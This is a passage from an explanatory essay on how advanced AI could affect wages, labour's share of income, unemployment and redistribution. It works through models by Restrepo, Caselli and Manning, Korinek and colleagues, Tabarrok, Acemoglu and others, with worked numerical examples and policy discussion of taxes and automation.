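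Restrepo is more sceptical about the human touch. He asks the reader to imagine an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and he doubts that many patients would still insist on a human. In his model, enough extra compute can always make up for the missing human. He still expects people to keep some work, such as hospitality or live performance, if the economy can grow without more of it. But pay for this work can't rise above the cost of automating it. He argues that people keep this work because so many of them are available to do it that their wages are too low to justify using compute instead.

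Even if Restrepo is wrong about the therapist, people would have to spend a lot on services from other people for those jobs to support everyone. Suppose an economy has an income of $100, of which workers get $60, and AI raises the income to $1,000 while taking over all work except those services. Total wages stay at $60 if people spend 6% of the new income on them, and fall to $30 if people spend 3%. Wealthy people already pay for human waiters, coaches and musicians, so 6% is not absurd, but the money would have to come mainly from whoever owns the machines.

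### A theorem about technology and wages

The most general argument for optimism doesn't depend on scarce compute or loyal customers. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) object that most predictions of doom for workers rest on verbal arguments, and they prove how new technology affects wages under a few standard assumptions.

With one good and one type of worker, the proof is short. Workers get what is left of output after the owners of capital have taken their return:

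w·L = F − (r + δ)·K

Here w is the wage, L the number of workers, F output after paying for materials, K the amount of capital, r the interest rate, and δ the rate at which capital wears out. Better technology raises F. Firms may respond by buying more capital, but they already buy it up to the point where the last unit adds just enough output to cover its cost, so buying a little more doesn't change what is left for workers. If r and δ stay the same, the whole gain goes to wages.

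Suppose output is $100, capital is worth $300, and its owners need 10% a year to cover interest and wear. They get $30 and workers get $70. An invention that raises output to $120 with the same capital raises wages to $90. But if the invention also raises the required return to 17%, owners get $51 and workers get $69, slightly less than the original $70.

Real economies have many goods and many kinds of workers, and Caselli and Manning prove three results for this case. First, the average real wage rises as long as machines and other investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data suggest that their relative price has fallen. Second, even if this condition fails, at least one type of worker must gain. Third, if people can move freely between occupations, every type gains, because workers eventually leave any occupation that falls behind. In the abstract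 of the 2019 version, Caselli and Manning state the second result more cautiously, calling a fall in everyone's wages unlikely.

These results depend on competitive markets, a constant interest rate, and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. Each condition could fail with AI. Companies that gain market power could keep the benefits by raising markups. If building robots took a rare mineral, the mine owners might capture the gains that would otherwise go to workers. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason why technology would raise the interest rate, but they assume an economy with no long-run growth, and faster growth is a standard reason for interest rates to rise. They also compare economies that have finished adjusting, so the theorem leaves out the years of transition.

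A more basic problem is that wages rise in the theorem because labour is scarce. Caselli and Manning briefly consider robots that are identical to people or better, and conclude that labour would no longer be scarce and that wages and all prices would fall to zero, a state they call total abundance. They add that no economy could get there instantly and that describing the transition would take another model. The theorem is therefore a good reply to the claim that a powerful enough tool must make workers poorer, but it doesn't cover AI that can do everything workers can.

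Like Kulveit, Byrnes thinks the division into "labour" and "capital" breaks down with AI, and that the unspoken assumptions behind the two words lead economists to overlook this case. A weaver replaced by a power loom can look for other work, but an AI that learns new trades can take over the weaver's next job as well. An economist who thinks of AI as capital may expect displaced workers to find new jobs without asking why AI wouldn't do those jobs too. This is a fair criticism of anyone who extrapolates from looms, but it applies less to Korinek and Suh or to Restrepo, who allow machines to do any task.

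### How labour's share can vanish without wages falling

In Restrepo's model, once machines do all the work that growth depends on, an hour of human work is worth the compute needed to do the same work. Suppose it would take 100 units of compute to do the work of the whole workforce, and each unit produces $1 of output. Total wages are then $100. If data centres also supply 100 units, output is $200 and workers get half. If data centres supply 9,900 units, output is $10,000 and workers still earn $100, which is 1% of output.

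Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, 10^21 for all existing computers, and up to 10^54 for computers in the distant future. By these numbers, existing computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, but future ones could make the brains of eight billion people a negligible share of total computing power. The estimate for existing computers dates from 2023, and an AI may need much more or less computation than a brain for the same job.

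Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AI. Suppose a small group of workers with the usual mix of skills moves to an island without AI, where they produce as much per person as people did before AI. If they had been earning less than that in the AI economy, their move would raise total output, because the AI economy would lose less than the island gained. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so no such move can raise output. The workers must therefore have been earning at least as much as people did before AI.

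This result depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. The islanders need nothing else, so AI can't raise the price of anything they use. If they also need farmland, energy or metals, they have to bid against data centres for them, and the argument fails, as Restrepo acknowledges. He thinks the damage would be limited, since AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, so people as a group couldn't lose. He is right, but a tenant could still lose, because the landlord gets the income from the land.

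The "level before AI" is also lower than today's wages, because Restrepo's baseline is an economy with no compute at all. Workers in 2026 already earn more than they would in that economy because they work alongside machines that can't yet do their jobs. In the table above, the wage under full automation equals the wage without any machines, but it is 56% below the peak. Wages could therefore fall far below today's level without going below Restrepo's floor, so the floor is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model.

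The floor applies to the sum of all wages, so it doesn't protect every group of workers. How a group's pay changes depends on what limits automation. If the limit is a shortage of compute, total wages rise smoothly, while workers in each trade see temporary declines and gradually move to other tasks. If companies have plenty of compute and are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut a group's pay. Once machines can do the last task that a skill was good for, the pay for that skill always drops to the cost of compute, because workers have no other task to use it on.

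Wages might also keep rising if AI does science in addition to other work. Restrepo's formula implies that each discovery would then make people more productive along with machines, so wages would grow, though more slowly than output. Korinek and Suh similarly find that automating innovation raises the returns to both labour and capital.

### Competition for land and energy

A small calculation shows what happens when the islanders do need land. Suppose land earns 30% of income and its amount is fixed, and machines and people are perfect substitutes in all work. The wage is then proportional to

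(land / (people + machine workers))^0.3

With nine machine workers for every person, output and land rents are five times what they were without machines, but the wage is half what it was. With 99 per person, output is 25 times as high and the wage is a quarter of what it was. Rents rise and wages fall because each extra machine worker makes labour more plentiful relative to land.

AI's effect on wages depends heavily on how closely it can replace people. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the stock of ordinary capital plays the role of land. If that stock stays fixed, more AI lowers wages only when the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above about 3. Below that, workers gain more from working with AI than they lose by competing with it. AI that is a good but imperfect substitute for people can therefore raise wages, but the elasticity for AI that can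 do everything people do is far above the threshold.

In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek compares this prospect with the centuries before industrialisation, when land was the scarce resource and labour was cheap because the population could grow until the land could feed no more people. Industry made labour scarce for the first time, and living standards in rich countries have since grown about twentyfold. If AI makes human-level intelligence as reproducible as machines, he expects labour to lose this special status, while land, raw materials and perhaps energy gain value relative to it. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) warns that pay could fall below what a person needs to stay alive.

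Smith takes this danger seriously too. He writes that horses' comparative advantage in pulling things didn't save them once motor vehicles arrived, because people found more profitable uses for the urban land and the labour that horses needed. Markets have harmed people in similar ways, and he cites the export crops that probably worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s, which killed millions. Owners of AI could likewise bid up the price of energy until other people can't afford fuel or even food.

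Smith expects governments to prevent this by taxing the owners of AI or limiting its use of resources. In a 2026 repost of the essay, he says it can be read as a case for some legal limit on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy people need. Such a limit would help workers by keeping energy affordable and by keeping compute scarce, which raises the ceiling on wages. It would also reduce output. Korinek and Suh find the same trade-off when they model slower automation, with large gains for workers and a growing loss of production. Smith is one of the best-known optimists about wages, but his optimism depends partly on governments restraining the market.

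### When work is worth too little to hire

People whose work is worth very little may also be unable to find a job at any wage. In the lesson example with AI-hours at $2, eight hours of teaching are worth $0.80. If training, supervising and insuring the teacher costs $5 a day, no employer will hire them, even at a wage of zero. Economists can usually ignore such costs because they are small compared with what a worker produces. Kulveit points out that this is already untrue for some people. Five-year-olds and adults with severe mental disabilities have a comparative advantage in something, but hardly anyone employs them.

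He expects new costs of this kind. AI systems may work at speeds that people can't match, or pass information to each other in a form that people can't read. If 100 AI workers at $2 an hour each had to wait an hour for one person's answer, the delay would cost $200, however little the person charged.

People nobody hires could still work for one another, as the workers on Restrepo's island do. A teacher could trade lessons for a neighbour's vegetables, whatever an AI's time costs. But the neighbour would have to own a field or be able to pay the rent on one.

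## What workers receive when labour's share of income falls

Workers as a group earn total output multiplied by the labour share. If an economy produces $100 and 60% of it goes to labour, workers earn $60. If output doubles to $200 while the share halves to 30%, they still earn $60. Workers are therefore not necessarily getting poorer when labour's share falls.

Pay would probably have grown without AI too, so the useful comparison is with what workers would have earned in that case. Suppose output would have grown 2% a year with a constant labour share. If AI changes the share from s₀ to s₁ over T years, workers as a group break even when output grows each year by

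g = 1.02 · (s₀/s₁)^(1/T) − 1

If labour's share of income falls from 60% to 30% in ten years, output has to grow about 9.3% a year for workers to earn as much as they would have without AI. China grew about that fast for three decades while it was catching up with richer countries, but no economy at the technological frontier has done so. If output grew 7.2% a year, workers would earn as much after ten years as they do today, which is 18% less than they would have earned without AI.

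What workers receive also depends on how quickly the share falls. Suppose growth is 5% a year and the share falls from 60% to 45%. Workers just break even after ten years. But if the whole fall happens in the first two years, they are 20% below where they would have been after two years, and still 13% below after five. Someone who retires in year five stops work before wages recover.

### Tabarrok's case for modest redistribution

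Alex Tabarrok, one of the free-market economists who signed *We Must Act Now*, concludes from this arithmetic that AI may require surprisingly little redistribution. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* is his own summary of the paper, on the blog he writes with Tyler Cowen. He starts from 2% growth and a 60% share, and asks how large a transfer would leave workers as a group no worse off after ten years. As a fraction of output, it is

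60% × (output without AI / output with AI) − labour share with AI

The table applies this formula to a range of cases. A zero means that workers break even or gain without any transfer.

| Annual growth with AI | Share falls to 45% | To 30% | To 15% | To zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| 5% | 0 | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 13% | 28% |
| 15% | 0 | 0 | 3% | 18% |

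Tabarrok compares three views of AI. A pessimist in the tradition of Acemoglu expects 2.1% growth and a labour share of 56.6%, which would require a transfer of 2.7% of GDP. Economists who share Tabarrok's optimism expect 4.1% growth and a labour share of 51.4%, which would require no transfer. The third view, which he attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is that the labour share falls to 22.9% but growth reaches 10%. A transfer of 5.3% of GDP would then be enough.

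The last two figures for transfers look similar, but they are very different shares of what capital owners gain from AI. In the pessimist's economy, AI adds so little that they would have to hand over nearly three quarters of their gains from it. In Amodei's, they would hand over about 9%. Tabarrok accepts that redistribution becomes very difficult if the labour share collapses while growth stays ordinary. His optimism depends on AI that can replace most workers also making the economy grow very fast.

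That link is plausible for AI that does everything, but a machine only has to be slightly cheaper than a worker to replace one. Suppose an insurer replaces a claims clerk who costs $50,000 a year with AI that costs $48,000. Until the clerk finds other work, labour income is $50,000 a year lower, while the insurer saves only $2,000.

The calculation also combines all workers' incomes. Even where the table shows zero, some workers, such as accountants, can have very large losses if others, such as electricians, gain as much.

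### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues at Anthropic published a model that estimates total labour income and its split between two groups of workers. The cognitive group covers management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62% of US employment. The other group includes builders, cleaners and drivers, whose work AI doesn't do directly in the model.

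The model splits work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and counts each contract reviewed as an instance. AI's share of the economy's work is the share of tasks it affects multiplied by the share of instances in which firms use it. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 50% of tasks and firms use it for 60% of the instances of those tasks, so it takes part in 30% of all work, or about half of cognitive work. It more than doubles productivity in the work it takes part in. In 90% of the instances where firms use AI, it replaces the worker, and the worker's pay for the task goes to capital instead. The milder scenarios assume that AI also creates new tasks for people, one for every two it automates in the modest case and one for every four in the substantial case.

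Pay in cognitive jobs falls slowly. In a year, it closes about half of the gap between the current wage and the wage that would keep everyone employed, so employers lay off the people they don't want at the current wage. A laid-off analyst can apply for work as an electrician, but is much less likely to get it than someone with experience. Korinek and colleagues estimate from US data that searching for work in the other group of jobs is normally 17% as effective as searching in one's own. They lower this to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one, because many people would be looking at once.

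The table shows the results at the start of 2030. All figures except the labour share and unemployment are differences from an economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
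| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, labour gets 45.2% of an economy that is 1.324 times as large as it would be without AI. Workers' total income therefore equals about 60% of the no-AI economy (0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60), which is almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Capital owners get practically all of the growth. The average wage of people with jobs is 9.7% higher, but about 8% fewer people are employed.

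Cognitive workers' pay falls by 11.5% and the number of cognitive jobs by 21.5%, so total wages for those jobs drop by 31%. Other occupations gain nearly the same amount. The faster wages adjust, the more of the loss comes through lower pay rather than unemployment. If cognitive pay fell at once to the level that keeps people employed, it would drop by 42% and unemployment would hardly rise. If pay barely adjusted, 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

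Total labour income comes out unchanged partly by coincidence. The result depends on how much more capital investors supply when the return on it rises, which is set by assumption in the model. In the main version, investors supply 3% more capital when its rental price rises by 1%. If they supplied only 1% more, machines would stay scarce and expensive, and the labour share and output in the extreme scenario would imply labour income about 17% below its path without AI. If investors supplied any amount at the usual return, labour income would be about 17% above that path. Caselli and Manning's theorem about rising wages assumes this last case, which is more realistic over decades than over four years.

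The model also assumes no rapid progress in robotics, so even its extreme scenario describes something much weaker than advanced AI. Builders and drivers gain because the economy needs more of their work and machines can't do it. With capable robots, they could lose their jobs too, and there might be no gains among other workers to offset the losses of cognitive workers.

The model also leaves out the effect of job losses on spending. When an analyst loses her job, she stops eating out, and the restaurant may lay off a waiter who never competed with AI. The model instead assumes that jobs outside the cognitive group grow while cognitive workers lose income, so it may understate unemployment. It also omits the boost to demand from building data centres, which would reduce unemployment.

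Anthropic sells the technology that the model describes, and gains if investors think AI is powerful and governments think its effects are manageable. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and they publish their equations and let anyone change the assumptions. Readers can easily check the arithmetic, but they may still not notice a force that the model leaves out. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version, lists outside economists' criticisms that the team hasn't yet addressed. Some reviewers doubt that the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink at all. Some regard the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others think the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

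Reviewers also object that the model can't follow individual workers. Its two groups are very broad. Registered nurses count as cognitive workers because that group includes all healthcare practitioners, although nurses do much of their work at a bedside.

### Compensating the workers who lose

Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income to its level without AI and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. That is about as much as the US spends in total on Social Security and Medicare, its main programmes for pensions and older people's health care. Korinek and colleagues know of no transfer on this scale in response to a new technology. When Chinese imports destroyed industries in parts of the United States, the winners mostly didn't compensate the losers.

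In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) welcomes the model but finds this too pessimistic. He used its code to extend the scenarios to ten years and found that only the modest one required any transfer to workers as a group. He accepts that some workers would still lose, but argues that compensating them would be easier than the 9% suggests.

Part of Tabarrok's argument is that labour can move between occupations as older workers retire and younger ones enter. If an accountant retires and a young person who would have become an accountant chooses nursing instead, nobody has to retrain. The Anthropic model allows for little of this, because in it new workers enter each group in proportion to its current size. Tabarrok admits that the effect will be small by 2030 but expects it to matter over ten years.

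A rough calculation supports him on both points. If a career lasts 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. If no one replaced them, cognitive employment would shrink by 8% or 9% between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, less than half of the extreme scenario's fall. Over ten years it would shrink by about 22%, enough to account for the whole fall. But then almost no young person could start a cognitive career for a decade. Those who had already trained for one would bear much of the harm, even if no older worker lost a job.

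Tabarrok also proposes moving taxes from wages to consumption. He assumes that in the long run, workers' share of consumption is about the same as their share of income. If that share is 45%, workers save the full dollar for each dollar cut from wage taxes and pay 45 cents of the dollar raised by the new consumption tax. A shift worth 5% of GDP would leave them better off by 2.75% of GDP, without raising total taxes.

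But this relief goes to everyone who works, including electricians whose pay has just risen by a third. Cognitive jobs account for about 43% of all wages in the extreme scenario, so if relief is proportional to pay, the people in them would get around 1.2% of GDP towards a loss of 9%. People without jobs pay no tax on wages, so they get nothing from the cut. Tabarrok agrees that unemployed workers would still need direct payments.

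He answers the claim about precedent with two cases in which governments raised large sums quickly. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, when the economy was shrinking, and Britain paid slave owners about 5% of GDP when it abolished slavery. But both sums are well below 9%. Displaced workers might also need support every year, whereas the US benefits were an emergency measure and the British compensation was a single payment. The British case is also an awkward model for protecting workers, because the money went to slave owners and none went to the people they had enslaved.

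Compensation is hardest if AI replaces many people without making the economy much richer. In an example from Korinek and colleagues, AI is as capable and widely used as in the substantial scenario, but 90% of its use replaces workers, it creates no new tasks for them, and capital is scarce. Output rises by 7.2%, and restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84% of that gain, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario. Tabarrok and the Anthropic team largely agree on this arithmetic, but disagree more about whether a government that could afford compensation would probably pay it.

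### Employment and pay up to late 2026

The labour share has reached a record low in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.9% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives 53.0% for the third quarter and also calls that a record low, which implies that the Bureau had revised its second-quarter figure upwards.

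These figures aren't directly comparable with the 60% in the models. They cover businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP, and leave out government and non-profit organisations, where pay makes up a large part of measured output. They also include an estimate of self-employed people's pay, because nobody can observe how much of a shop owner's income is pay and how much is profit. The Bureau assumes the owner's hourly pay is the same as an employee's.

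AI is not an obvious cause of the record. The labour share had been falling for decades before chatbots appeared. The Bureau first estimated that in the second quarter of 2026, business prices rose at an annual rate of 7%, and businesses' non-labour payments per unit of output, including profits, rose at 14%. Productivity rose at only 2.1%, even after the Bureau revised its estimate upwards. Large-scale automation should make productivity grow fast, so this looks more like a jump in prices that wages hadn't caught up with. In the year to the third quarter, productivity grew by 2.1%, its average since 1947, and hourly pay grew by 1.0% after inflation.

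Employment data show a clearer pattern among young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026 and finds no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap among young workers has widened steadily since the study's first version in August 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) now tracks employment by age and AI exposure every month with ADP, which supplies the payroll data.

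The 19% measures how far young people's employment in exposed occupations fell behind their employment in less exposed ones, not the share who lost their jobs. If employment in less exposed occupations grew from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would mean that exposed employment fell from 100 to 89. A graduate who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer widens the gap without being unemployed, because that choice lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the other. Tabarrok hopes for this kind of adjustment through entry, but the gap alone doesn't show how many young people make such a switch and how many are out of work.

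AI may not explain the whole gap either. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google attributed the decline to interest rates. Software companies hire many young people into jobs exposed to AI and often depend on investors' money, which became more expensive in 2022. Firms that cut costs usually stop hiring before they dismiss experienced staff, so a hiring freeze would hurt young workers most whatever caused it. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites other studies that found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain from 2022. That is early for AI to be the only cause, since ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year.

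The interest-rate explanation also has weaknesses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the decline after controlling for other economic shocks, and the effect of a single rise in rates should fade, but the gap was still growing in 2026. AI probably explains some of the decline, but researchers can't tell exactly how much with this method. As Brookings describes, they combine a score for each occupation's exposure to AI with employment records and look for a correlation. Exposed occupations differ from others in many other ways that could affect employment, including how much they grew during the pandemic and how easily companies can move the work abroad.

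National statistics may also be too coarse to pick up AI's effects yet. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks and that firms used it in 10% of the instances of those tasks, or 1.4% of all work. Their three scenarios start from these figures and barely differ before the end of 2027, so today's calm labour market fits all of them. Korinek says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* that he expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are growing. Unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signs.

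Even good data on current AI would leave the effects of much more capable systems uncertain. In an example from Korinek and Suh's model, wages more than double by the time machines can do half of all tasks, then fall back to where they started. Experienced workers who keep their jobs and get raises in 2026 could be seeing the start of lasting gains, or of a similar rise and fall.

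## Whether firms automate at the right speed and in the right direction

The speed at which pay and employment change depends on many separate decisions by employers. A call centre that pays $30 for an hour of an agent's work will switch to AI that handles the same calls for $28. It starts with the calls that machines handle best, such as password resets, and stops when automating the next kind of call would cost as much as leaving it with a person.

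This is often also the right choice for society. If the agent moves to a job where she produces $30 an hour, the economy gains $30 of other work for $28 of chips, electricity and software. But suppose she can't find another job and values her free time at $10 an hour. The call centre then uses $28 of resources to free up time worth $10. Society loses $18 an hour, although the company gains $2.

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for machines that displace workers while barely lowering costs. The last task a firm automates is always an example, because the firm is nearly indifferent between having a person or a machine do it. Leaving that task to a person would cost very little, so even a small distortion in wages or machine prices can make automating it harmful.

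### Taxes on workers and machines

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the United States taxes labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half the decline came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of a machine from taxable profits sooner.

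Suppose an employer pays $100 for a piece of work. Taxes take $30, and the remaining $70 is just enough to make the job worth taking. A machine could do the work for $95, of which $2 is tax. The employer saves $5 by automating, but the economy uses $93 of resources to replace $70 worth of the worker's time. Society loses $23 if the worker then stops working, but gains $7 if she finds an equally productive job. The tax bias toward machines therefore does harm only to the extent that automation lowers total employment.

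In the model, the best tax rates are about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Moving to them from the tax system of the 2010s would raise employment by 4% and shrink the range of automated tasks by about as much. The welfare gain would be equivalent to only a 0.38% rise in consumption, partly because the extra workers would give up time they also valued.

If governments can't set these rates, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend an automation tax of about 10%, so that firms would automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10%. The tax would apply only to tasks in which people still have a comparative advantage. They would even combine a slightly higher automation tax with lower taxes on other capital, because workers gain when firms use more equipment for tasks that machines clearly do better.

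US policy has since moved the other way. From 2018 to 2022, firms could deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they bought it. Congress then phased this out, but restored it permanently in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that the change cut the tax rate on new corporate equipment from 10.8% to 3.3%, and on off-the-shelf software from 20.2% to 1.8%. These figures come from a different method, so they don't continue the earlier series. For equipment that a corporation buys entirely with borrowed money, the rate is now about minus 21%, which is a subsidy. The Joint Committee on Taxation (2025) estimated that the full deduction would reduce revenue by $362.7 billion over ten years. The Congressional Research Service still expects business investment to rise by only about 1.4%.

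The best tax rates depend on how strongly capital and labour respond to taxes, since a good tax system taxes the more responsive one less. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the two respond about equally. In comments published with their paper, the economists Lawrence Katz and Eric Zwick question this. Zwick cites estimates for capital that are roughly 10 to 20 times as high. If those estimates are right, the best tax on capital in the model would be much lower.

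Zwick also points to evidence that tax breaks for machines have not reduced employment. Counties that benefited more from the faster deductions had 3.3% more investment and 2% more employment than those that benefited less, with no change in wages. Some of those jobs may have moved from elsewhere, and the equipment of that period could not do most office work. The finding is still strong evidence against assuming that cheaper equipment means fewer jobs.

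### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

A worker who loses her job to AI may need a year or two to find equally good work, and banks rarely lend to people without an income. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) shows that these two problems can make firms automate too fast.

Suppose automating now instead of a year from now costs a displaced worker $20,000 this year but brings her an extra $22,000 next year, because higher productivity raises her wage. If she can borrow $20,000 at 5% interest, she repays $21,000 next year and comes out $1,000 ahead. But if nobody will lend to her, she falls behind on the rent, and a dollar this year matters far more to her than a dollar next year. Firms weigh present costs against future profits at the market interest rate, so they automate now anyway.

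Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government that can't fully solve the borrowing problem should slow automation down, even if it doesn't care about inequality. In the 2022 version of their paper, the best policy raises welfare by 4%, and slowing automation brings important gains even with generous social insurance. In the abstract of the published version, they claim only "meaningful" gains, so the 4% is best treated as a rough estimate.

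The model is about workers who move slowly to other jobs. If advanced AI leaves no other jobs, a loan wouldn't help, because the worker could never repay it. Delay would then postpone the loss of income without reducing it.

### The spending that layoffs remove

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs. Its head, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of them unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Workers are also customers, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) conclude in *The AI Layoff Trap* that even firms that can see their customers losing income wouldn't hold back.

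In their game, N identical firms sell to the same customers, and each decides what share of its jobs to automate. Automating a job saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI, but it also reduces spending on the industry's products by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the wage, λ the share of income that workers spend on these products, and η the share of lost pay that they recover through new jobs or benefits. Since the firms split the market equally, the one that automates bears only ℓ/N of the loss. Each further job is harder to automate, and the number k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. A firm earns most by automating a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, but the firms' combined profit is highest at (s − ℓ)/k.

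The table applies these formulas to a wage of $100, an AI cost of $30 and a k of $100. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products and, except where noted, recover 30% of lost pay.

| | Share each firm automates | Share that maximises combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | 35% | 35% |
| Two firms | 52.5% | 35% |
| Seven firms | 65% | 35% |
| Seven firms, owners spend half their profits on the industry's products | 61% | 35% |
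| Seven firms, workers recover all their pay | 70% | 70% |
| Seven firms, workers end up earning 20% more | 71% | 80% |

With seven firms, automation raises each firm's profit by about $1.60 per job, but would raise it by $6.10 if they all stopped at 35%. A firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, so firms would break a promise to stop at 35%. Competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller part of the loss. If the AI cost $80 and all jobs were equally easy to automate, each of the seven firms would automate everything and end up $15 per job worse off than if none had automated any. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax equal to the loss that falls on rivals, which is $30 per automated job in the seven-firm example.

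The last two rows show that the result depends heavily on what happens to displaced workers. If they quickly find equally good jobs, there is no excess automation, and if they find better ones, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think excess automation is more likely, because workers who lost their jobs in the past usually suffered large, lasting drops in pay.

Their conclusion is weaker once we account for where the saved wages go. What a firm stops paying its workers goes to its owners, to the AI's supplier and to the engineers who install it. Even when owners spend half their profits on the industry's products, the model shows little improvement, because the last jobs that a firm automates bring in hardly any extra profit. But the model still assumes that the payments to suppliers and engineers leave the industry for good. That is reasonable for a single industry, since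 an engineer who installs software for a restaurant chain may never eat there. In the whole economy, however, the engineer's spending becomes income for other businesses. Total spending falls only if the people who receive the money try to save more than businesses want to invest. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many industries would show a larger problem, because layoffs in one would hurt sales in the others, but this leaves out the sales that industries gain when the new income is spent.

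They also find that a universal basic income wouldn't help, because a fixed payment raises spending by the same amount however many people firms lay off. A central bank that aims for steady total spending, by contrast, does more when layoffs do more damage. If it replaced all the lost spending, one firm's layoffs would no longer hurt the others, and the model would give the same result as when workers recover all their pay. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* describes a similar slump, in which automation lowers all firms' sales and profits if the effect on demand is strong enough, and then considers how a central bank might react. That reaction could fall short, because interest rates can't go far below zero and cheap credit also makes machines cheaper, which encourages more automation.

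The model also measures everything in dollars, and it assumes that firms always sell all they produce. When spending falls, prices fall too, and buyers get the same goods for less. A displaced worker can still be much poorer, but the firms' lost revenue is not in itself a loss to society. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates the gains to consumers when AI raises output, and that layoffs haven't yet reached the scale at which the trap would show up in the data. Their argument is most convincing for a deep recession in which layoffs come faster than policy can respond. It doesn't show that competitive firms generally automate too much.

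### What inventors choose to develop

Firms can only choose among machines that somebody has invented. Acemoglu thinks inventors put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into making them more productive or creating new tasks for them.

In an extension of the tax model, Acemoglu and colleagues explain how this could happen even with ideal tax rates. Inventors earn only part of the value their inventions create, so the most profitable research isn't always the most useful. Research also builds on earlier research, so if a field has spent decades on replacing people, the next step in that direction is cheaper than starting in another. They compare this with energy, where a carbon tax alone may not be enough if dirty technologies have a long head start, and governments may also need to subsidise research into clean ones.

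Bargaining over pay can add to the bias. Suppose a crane operator earns $60 an hour because of a strong union but would produce work worth only $35 an hour in another job. A port that replaces him with a machine costing $50 an hour saves $10 an hour, while society uses $50 of resources to free up work worth $35. Inventors who sell to ports will try to develop machines like this one, because well-paid workers are the most profitable to replace.

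In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) try to identify which inventions are good for workers. Whether an invention helps them depends on whether it complements labour, how large labour's share is in producing the goods involved, and how well off the affected workers are. Korinek and Stiglitz (2020) gave intelligent assistants that make people more productive as an example of a labour-friendly invention. Steering innovation towards such inventions brings larger benefits where safety nets work badly, because better jobs then partly substitute for redistribution.

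Korinek and Stiglitz find that as technology lowers the value of labour, the benefits of steering first grow, but past a critical point they shrink and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. It makes little sense to design machines to keep people productive when people add almost nothing to what the machines produce. Steering is therefore mainly a policy for the years before advanced AI, unless it prevents advanced AI altogether, as Acemoglu would like.

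### The case for leaving the decision to firms

Governments would have to tell harmful automation from useful automation, and Katz doubts that they can. The US tax code can treat software differently from buildings, but it can't separate software that replaces a nurse from software that helps her. Firms would also relabel their purchases. Zwick notes that after Congress allowed faster deductions for some assets, a consulting industry grew up to help firms reclassify parts of buildings as eligible equipment.

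Katz gives the example of driverless long-haul lorries. If roads and warehouses adapted to them, transport could become so much cheaper that small producers could sell fresh food across the country, and local drivers and logistics workers would find new jobs. But in their first few years the lorries might look like so-so automation, displacing many drivers for a modest saving, and an official who judged them on those years would probably tax them.

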